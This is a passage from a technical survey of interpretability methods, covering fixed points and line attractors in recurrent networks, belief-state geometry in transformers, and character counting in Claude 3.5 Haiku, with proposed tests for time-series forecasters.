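| 0.99 | 79% | fades with a time constant of about 100 hours |
| 1 | 100% | stays, as a permanent memory |
| 0.99·exp(2πi/24) | 79% | turns by 15 degrees an hour, so it is a slowly fading daily cycle |
| 1.01 | 127% | grows until the rule stops being linear |

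Sussillo and Barak write their networks in continuous time, where a lasting memory has an eigenvalue near 0 instead of 1, but the interpretation is the same.

Eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates used to write the state, so a researcher can find the daily cycle without knowing which directions represent it. For the same reason, a researcher can't use eigenvalues to distinguish some of the methods for predicting a spring's motion. The recurrence *x*(*t*+1) = 1.932*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*−1) and the matrix exponential both have the eigenvalues exp(±2πi/24), because they describe the same motion in different coordinates.

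In one example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrived at random times on three inputs, and each output had to hold the sign of its input's last pulse. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddle points, which attract the state along every direction but one and push it away along that one. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

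To test whether the saddle points control the switching, the researchers varied the size of a pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle point before returning to the old memory, until a large enough pulse moved it to the new one. This test changed the input and tracked the effect, so it is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone.

A second network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input setting the frequency. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions whose eigenvalues gave nearly the right frequency. The network's state never came near these points during the task, but the linear approximation around them still described the oscillation well.

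### How a sentiment classifier adds up words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and label it positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM has gates that control how much of its state each input replaces.

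They found about 500 approximate fixed points in the network, lying along a curve called a line attractor. The network's state quickly moves to this curve from elsewhere, then stays almost still until a new input pushes it. Its position on the curve is therefore a running total of the sentiment of the words so far. Words such as "amazing" push it towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it.

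The linear rule shows how a word does this. A word **x** that comes *k* steps before the end of the review changes the final state by approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\;\mathbf r_a\,\big(\boldsymbol\ell_a^{\top}J_{\text{in}}\mathbf x\big).$$

Here *J*_in**x** is the word's immediate effect on the state. The left eigenvector **ℓ**_*a* determines how much of that effect enters pattern *a*, and the right eigenvector **r**_*a* is the direction in which the pattern moves the state. For the slowest pattern, this amount was positive for positive words, negative for negative words and near zero for neutral words, and its right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points.

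The slowest pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the slowest pattern keeps about 84% of the first word's effect until the end of the review, while the next two keep about 17%. Most of the other patterns fade much sooner.

This account is closer to a mechanism than a probe's result is, because *J* comes from the network's own rule and gives the effect of any small change to the state. It is less clear how well the account reproduces the network. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state from the linear rule at the nearest fixed point, the error was about 10% of the state's length. But a state that barely moves from one word to the next is easy to predict, and the result lacks a baseline that assumes the state doesn't change.

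Over a whole review, the linear version drifted away from the network and classified much worse. A line attractor makes this likely because it preserves errors along with evidence. If each of 175 words adds an error along the attractor, the total is about 13 times the error from one word when the errors are independent, and 175 times when they all point the same way. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the linear version failed because it approximated the network inaccurately, not because the task requires a nonlinear rule.

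Adding up words also ignores their order. A bag-of-words model, which only counts words, scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM. On the IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent networks. The line attractor can therefore explain most of the accuracy, but not whatever the LSTM does with phrases like "not bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies how networks handle modifier words. In one experiment, it uses an artificial task where "not" reverses the sentiment of words in the next four steps and "extremely" strengthens that of the next word. A GRU, a gated network simpler than an LSTM, again developed a line attractor with an eigenvalue close to 1. It also had patterns of activity that decayed faster, at rates matching how quickly the effects of the two modifiers fade.

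With more than two classes, the running total needs more dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier work in which networks with *N* classes formed an attractor with *N* − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

An account of one network is more useful if it also holds for others trained on the same task. The same group tested this on a much larger scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures and varying the size, activation function, regularisation strength and random seed. The tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

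For the three-bit memory task, each network was turned into a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. These graphs were very similar across architectures. In the adding task, all architectures approximated a line attractor, but networks without gates held the total in a single pattern, while gated networks spread it over many patterns with eigenvalues near 1.

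The agreement is partly a result of how the networks were compared. Two graphs can only be compared if they have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number. They excluded fewer than 10% of the networks, but these were the ones most likely to have learned a different solution.

The networks' activations differed much more. A similarity score based on correlations between activations grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA, the score that Wiliński and colleagues used to compare layers in forecasters, gave similar groupings. In one test of networks without gates, trained and untrained networks were on average more alike than trained networks with different activation functions. Two forecasters may therefore have similar activations only because they were built alike, and they may share a method even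 if their activations differ.

### Sequence positions stored by size

Unlike most other tools in use, fixed-point analysis makes no assumption about which directions carry which features. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks in which the other tools' assumption fails. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them, so the state has to hold the whole sequence when the input ends.

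The smallest networks appear to store each token at a different scale. For example, with two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), a network might add the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of its size.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

To repeat "A, B", the network first outputs A, the symbol with the largest entry. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.1), so the next output is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each output peels off a layer.

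A linear probe can recover the first token from these states but not the second. The four states lie on a straight line in the order of the table, and the second token alternates between A and B along it, so no single threshold separates the two. Adding a fixed "second token is B" vector also fails, because the required change depends on whether the second token is currently A or B.

To find out how each GRU stores its tokens, Csordás and colleagues tried three interventions on the final state. In the first, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position in the sequence. They then replaced one position's dimensions with those from a run on another sequence. If the network stores positions in separate directions, it should output the original sequence with only that token changed. The second intervention did the same for pairs of neighbouring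 tokens. The third tested for layers by adding the difference between a new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a learned scale for position *j*:

$$\mathbf s_j=\mathbf g\,\boldsymbol\gamma^{\,j}+\boldsymbol\beta j+\mathbf b .$$

The table gives the share of sequences that each network repeated correctly, and the share that came out as intended after each intervention.

| Units | Task accuracy | Separate directions, single tokens | Separate directions, pairs | Scaled layers |
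|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is misleading on its own, because scaled layers also work in the largest networks, where every position has its own directions. Csordás and colleagues think they work there because all the networks close their gates as the sequence goes on, which the learned scales can imitate. The case for onions depends on the smallest networks, where both tests for separate directions fail. The same search for directions succeeded in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, which is evidence against a technical failure. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that set how the scale changes with position, the third intervention worked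 only 21% of the time.

Probe results on the 64-unit networks were consistent with this. Neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence from the state at once. A probe that output one token at a time and took each token back as input could decode it, and so could a probe designed for onion representations.

Peeling depends on a fixed set of symbols. Suppose a network stores two readings as the first plus a tenth of the second. If readings are whole numbers from 0 to 9, a state of 5.3 can only mean 5 and 3. If they can be any number, it could also mean 5.1 and 2. Onion memory is therefore more plausible in models that sort values into bins, as Chronos-T5 does, than in models that take patches of unrounded values as input. However, Chronos-T5 is a transformer. Researchers have found curved representations in transformers, but Csordás and colleagues did not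 look for onion memory in them.

### Transformers keep the past instead of a state

A transformer doesn't have to compress its input into one vector, because attention can read any earlier token. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size state must fail at copying once the sequence is long enough. Two sequences that lead to the same state get the same continuation. To copy correctly, the model therefore needs a different state for every sequence, but at long lengths there are more possible sequences than states.

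To copy from a context of 512 Chronos-T5 tokens, a recurrent forecaster would have to store about 12 bits per token, or 6,144 bits. A state of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold up to 16,384 bits, so capacity alone doesn't rule out context parroting at this length. But the network would have to use its state very efficiently, while a transformer needs only an attention head that finds the right place to copy from.

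Researchers can still treat a transformer as a dynamical system whose state is its input window. At each step, the forecast joins the window and the oldest value drops out. Instance normalisation makes it harder to linearise this system around a flat forecast. It rescales a wave of any size to the same size before it reaches the layers, so the nonlinear part of the update rule never becomes small, however close the window is to flat. A researcher could instead linearise around a repeating daily cycle and measure how a small disturbance changes from one day to the next.

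*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* compares attention with a linear recurrence. In a single head that reads plain values, the forecast is a weighted sum of past values. Attention weights are positive, and the head multiplies them all by the same output weight, so all the coefficients have the same sign.

The study tested this on a vibrating mass, using a head that took the last two positions as input. With a stiff spring, the correct coefficients were −0.44 and −0.98, and the head reproduced the motion. With a softer spring, the correct coefficients had opposite signs, and the head missed the spring's natural frequency. Adding a second head fixed this, because its output could have the other sign.

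The correct coefficients for two past values are 2*r* cos θ and −*r*², where the cycle advances by an angle θ and shrinks by a factor *r* at each step. They share a sign only if θ is more than 90 degrees, which means fewer than four readings per cycle. The stiff spring had 3.5 readings per cycle and the soft one had 7. For the imaginary city's hourly cycle, the coefficients are 1.932 and −1, so one head can't use this recurrence, though it can copy the value from 24 steps back with a single positive weight. With patches of 32 hours, both coefficients are −1, so one head could give each of the last two patches a weight of ½ and multiply the result by −2. Token size therefore affects which methods a model can easily learn.

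### Delay embeddings

A single reading often doesn't determine the state of a system. If a city's electricity demand is 1,000 megawatts, it may be rising in the morning or falling at night, and the reading from an hour earlier shows which. Delay embedding uses past readings to supply the missing information. Takens proved in 1981 that, under mild conditions, 2*d* + 1 readings are enough to identify the state if the system's motion settles onto a surface of *d* dimensions.

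*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* examines delay embedding in a one-layer transformer that forecasts an oscillator from its last five positions. Each position had two distinct attention outputs, one for each phase of the cycle in which that position occurs. Without information about the order of the inputs, attention averaged the five positions. This average can still help, because the latest position is above it when the series is rising and below it when the series is falling.

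A model can still fail to recover a system's shape when it has enough history. In a second system, five readings should have been enough to recover a two-dimensional surface, but models with two internal dimensions flattened it into a thick curve and trained unreliably, while models with three did better.

Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, compared transformers with a state-space model. State-space models carry a state forward as recurrent networks do, but many of them use a linear rule:

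$$\mathbf h_{t+1}=A\mathbf h_t+B\mathbf x_t .$$

The eigenvalues of *A* then describe the layer's memory exactly, wherever the state is, so researchers don't need to search for fixed points. In the Linear Recurrent Unit, the model that Ostrow and colleagues used, *A* is diagonal, so its eigenvalues can be read directly from the weights. This advantage is limited because the layers around the linear rule are still nonlinear, and in selective models such as Mamba the rule itself changes with the input.

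Ostrow and colleagues trained one-layer transformers and state-space models to forecast one noisy variable of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. They trained probes to recover the two variables the models never saw. The state-space models did better on every measure even before training, and the transformers gradually approached them.

An untrained state-space model has this head start because its state already holds a mixture of recent inputs, which is a kind of delay embedding. The random-weight control is therefore especially important when probing these models.

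Models with better probe scores also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.76 for nonlinear probes and 0.56 for linear ones. But these correlations seem to pool both architectures. The state-space models had better probe scores and lower forecast errors, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated within each architecture. Ostrow and colleagues also didn't change the variables the probes recovered inside a model to see whether the forecast changed.

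They also concluded that the state-space models are more sensitive to noise, because adding noise raised those models' error by a larger percentage. Comparing percentages favours the transformers, because they started from a higher error and the same absolute increase is therefore a smaller percentage. The state-space models had lower error than the transformers at every noise level.

Among leading forecasters, TiRex-2 would be a natural model to examine with fixed points because it uses recurrent blocks over time. If each patch covered 32 hours, a daily cycle that fades by 1% an hour would have an eigenvalue of size 0.725. A four-day cycle would turn by the same angle per patch, so the researcher would have to decode the pattern into hourly values to tell the two apart. Scaling the daily pattern in the state should then change the size of the daily swing in the forecast without changing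 the forecast's level.

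## Belief states and character counting in transformers

A recurrent network's state has to hold everything the network will need from the past. If a known random process produced the sequence, we can derive exactly what information any kind of network needs, and researchers have looked for that information in small transformers. Researchers at Anthropic had no such theory for the large language model they studied, but they traced most of a computation through it.

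### What a good predictor has to keep track of

A hidden Markov process has a few states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. Suppose there are two states, each persisting with probability 0.9. The first emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit a 0. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should now give the first state a probability of

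$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}=0.727 .$$

The process may then switch, so the probability of the first state at the next step is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. This probability is the observer's belief state, and it contains all the information from the past that helps to predict the future. For example, it gives a probability of 0.641 that the next symbol is a 1. A second 1 raises the belief to 0.781, and a long run of 1s raises it towards a limit of 0.851.

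With three states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a three-state process called Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the process's next symbol, without giving it any information about the states. They then used linear regression to find a map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the exact belief for each input. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in detail.

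A regression with 64 inputs might produce an intricate picture by accident, so they ran several controls. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. The regression's error also fell as the transformer was trained.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its beliefs are equivalent to its next-symbol probabilities. With the published parameters, the probability of the symbol A is 0.114 + 0.659*b*, where *b* is the belief in the state that favours A. The belief can therefore be calculated from the output of any model that predicts well, and approximately from the layer before.

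Other processes separate the two. One such process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Whether an observer has seen only "01" or only "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is always 0 in the first case and 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A model has to distinguish the two cases to predict well one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested a more complex process of this kind, with 36 belief states. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). No single layer held the whole geometry, so the regression needed the activations of all layers together, which gave it several times as many parameters to fit. But Shai and colleagues report the shuffling and cross-validation checks only for Mess3. *Large Language Models Develop Belief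 State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the question to large language models and also distinguishes beliefs from next-symbol probabilities.

### A probe that reads the belief but can't change it

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses these beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did so in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They steered the same trained network by changing its activations along the probe's directions, then compared the output with the correct prediction for the new belief. A probe fitted with ordinary regression, as in Shai and colleagues' work, recovered the belief almost perfectly, but steering with it had practically no effect. They then tried ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights, and chose the λ that gave the best steering. Compared with the ordinary regression probe, this probe's reading error was about 40 times larger, but its steering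 error was about 110 times smaller.

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where *n* is the number of samples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, and another has a variance of 10⁻⁸ and a covariance of 10⁻⁶. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 100. The second direction barely affects the probe's reading, because the activations hardly vary along it. But the smallest edit that raises the reading by 1 lies almost entirely along this second direction, which the rest of the network may ignore. With λ/*n* = 0.001, the weights become 0.4995 and 0.001, and the edit follows the first direction instead.

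In the real network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The activations came from just after a normalisation step that subtracts each vector's own mean. That step leaves one direction with no variation except rounding error, which may be the direction that held most of the probe's weight.

The ridge probe shows that the output depends on the belief, but Emneby and colleagues edited the activations immediately before the output stage. In Mess3, changing the belief there amounts to changing the prediction, so the test doesn't show that earlier layers work with beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) inserts beliefs from one sequence into the run on another and finds that partial insertion gives intermediate predictions.

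Training may also contribute less to these representations than the fractal suggests. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on four-state processes and measured probe error as the divergence between the belief states the probe predicted and the exact ones. In the easiest setting, the error was 0.029 for trained networks, 0.032 for untrained ones and 0.027 for a probe that received only the last four symbols. These belief states depend mostly on recent symbols, which even an untrained transformer's activations retain. In Shai and colleagues' network, however, the error fell during training, so training improved at least that representation.

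### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before, but an attention layer reads all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer adds up separate evidence from each past symbol, giving older symbols less weight.

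In the two-state example, a single 1 raises the belief for the next step by 0.182, and this effect is multiplied by 0.8 with every further step. After two 1s, the sum gives 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.8 × 0.182 = 0.827, but the correct belief is 0.781. After a long run of 1s, it gives 1.41, which is too large to be a probability. The MLP that follows attention has to correct these sums. In the trained transformer, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the true one and was close to what the sums predict. The true fractal appeared after the MLP.

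The theory also makes predictions about the weights. For Mess3, it predicts that attention to a symbol *n* steps back is proportional to (1 − 3*x*)^*n*, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The measured attention matched this. If *x* is above one third, the contributions alternate in sign, which a single head can't produce, as with the softly sprung mass in the previous section. One-head transformers did worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

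Few accounts of a network predict its weights this closely. But the match was close only when each state emitted its favoured symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and in Shai and colleagues' process that probability was 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues do not settle how the MLP contributes, and they compared the weights with predictions but did not intervene on the weights.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

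Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so language models learn to predict where the lines break. This is hard because the tokens a model receives come without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. In their main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 52 with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

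They began with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features responded to the position in the line, each over a limited range such as 35 to 55 characters. They then rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions.

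A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 because this curve moves steadily in one direction, but the probe would not have revealed how the curve twists in others. Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried probing and patching without the features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for single directions.

### Why a count lies on a curve

If a model stored the count as the length of a vector, 150 would need a vector 150 times as long as 1. The small recurrent networks that stored tokens by size faced a similar problem. A transformer's normalisation steps also remove differences in length. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions and lose the information that 41 is next to 42.

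A clock face is a good compromise. Put 150 counts around a circle of radius 1, and neighbours are 0.042 apart. Now use two circles, with the second turning five times as fast, like the minute hand of a clock. If the vector's total length stays at 1, neighbours are 0.151 apart, more than three times as far, at a cost of only two more dimensions. The similarity between two counts *d* apart is then

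$$\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi d}{150}+\tfrac12\cos\frac{10\pi d}{150}.$$

The similarity between two counts falls from 1 to −0.10 when they are 15 apart, then rises to 0.65 when they are 30 apart and the fast hand is back in the same place. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall in Haiku, and showed that it appears whenever many neighbouring values have to fit into a few dimensions. Such waves still describe the count's curve well, even though the count doesn't wrap round as a clock does.

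The curve may cover only the counts that usually occur in a model's input. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an idealised helix to the character count in a language model, with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 for 20 to 300.

### From the count to the line break

Attention heads in the first layer produce the count by measuring how far back the last line break is. One head attends to the break for about four tokens, during which it writes a count of 5 to 20. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens and writes a count of about 40, adjusted for whether those tokens are long or short. Other heads do the same at other distances. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs add up to the curve, which heads in the second layer then sharpen.

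Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which the model stores at the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues call them boundary heads. On a single circle, such a head's match between a count *i* and a width *k* would be

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k-i-r)\big),$$

where ω is the angle per character and *r* is an offset built into the head's weights. The match is best when *r* characters remain, whatever the width of the line. This is where the curve is useful, because the head only has to rotate one curve relative to the other. If both numbers were stored on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line.

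A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, it ranked a position with a line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

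### Changing the count inside the model

Removing the six-dimensional subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Replacing the number of characters remaining had the same effect. These substitutions are much more specific than steering with a large vector, but the paper shows them on only this one prompt.

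Gurnee and colleagues also used this account to predict how to mislead the model. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. When the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The pairs that disrupted it most were mainly from code, and they also tended to draw the counting heads' attention away from the line break.

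Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, perhaps by taking the longest or a moving average. They also don't explain how it handles words made of multiple tokens, plausible next words of different lengths, or uncertainty in its own count. They describe how the model chooses the next word only in terms of features, and haven't found the underlying geometry.

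### How autoencoders cut a curve into pieces

Sparse autoencoders can split a continuous quantity among many latents, as with the ten features that led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve. Suppose an autoencoder has *n* latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Two neighbouring latents can reproduce any point between them exactly, but the point halfway between them needs a total strength of 1/cos(π/*n*), which is 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. If training penalises total strength, adding latents therefore reduces the loss, even though four can already reproduce the whole circle exactly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this tiling with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and warns that it may use up latents that could have represented rarer features.

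*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds the same fragmentation in a larger model, Llama 3.1-8B. Each latent detects a small stretch of a curve, so only many latents together capture its shape. But the pieces don't always get smaller as the dictionary grows. Gurnee and colleagues found that features covered similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, except for some that split by line width.

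In a forecaster, the phase of a daily cycle could be split across many latents, such as one for morning and one for evening. Each would be active for only a small part of the day, so removing one would reduce average accuracy only slightly, even if the forecast relied on the phase. Each would also correlate only weakly with the presence of a cycle, and Mishra's labelling method for Chronos-T5 might leave it as "unknown".

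### Autoencoders for features that last

A standard autoencoder processes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that latents at different times are independent, which describes language poorly. The paper's alternative splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder that represents new information.

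*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead divides the latents into two groups, one for properties of the whole passage, such as its topic, and one for details of single tokens. Training rewards the first group for staying similar from one token to the next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that both methods fix the division in advance, and learns a separate timescale for each latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that temporal autoencoders still learn to reconstruct single tokens, and uses longer chunks of text instead.

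These methods would need changes to suit forecasting models. The length and size of a daily cycle stay constant through a series, but its phase changes at every token. With 32-hour patches, the phase turns by 120 degrees between patches, so neighbouring phase vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5, and rewarding similarity would discourage representing phase. A single timescale can describe a feature that fades, but a cycle needs at least two latents that rotate into each other. The split in *Priors in Time* looks more promising, because earlier patches can be used to predict phase but not a sudden level shift.

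### The same tests for phase and elapsed time

To test phase as thoroughly as Gurnee and colleagues tested the character count, a researcher would average a forecaster's activations at each hour of the daily cycle, then replace the averages for one phase with those for a phase six hours later at every patch. This should move the forecast peak by six hours and leave its level and height unchanged. Finding a circle in the activations would be weak evidence, because a clean wave already traces a circle in the raw patch values as its phase changes, so even an untrained network would show one.

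Elapsed time is a better target because, like the character count, it isn't already in the input. Suppose each pump runs for its own fixed number of hours, such as 20, and then rests for a random time. To forecast when a pump will stop, a model has to work out how long the pump has been running and compare that with the length of its earlier runs, just as Haiku compares a character count with a line width. The researcher would first have to check that the model can do this. If it can, replacing the average activations for 10 hours of running with those for 15 should move the predicted stop five hours earlier.

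The "@@" test also has an equivalent here. Suppose the pump started 12 hours ago but was off for the eighth hour. A model that counts from the most recent start would forecast that the pump stops in 16 hours. A model that matches the recent data to the most similar earlier stretch would find one that differs in a single hour, and forecast that the pump stops in eight hours.
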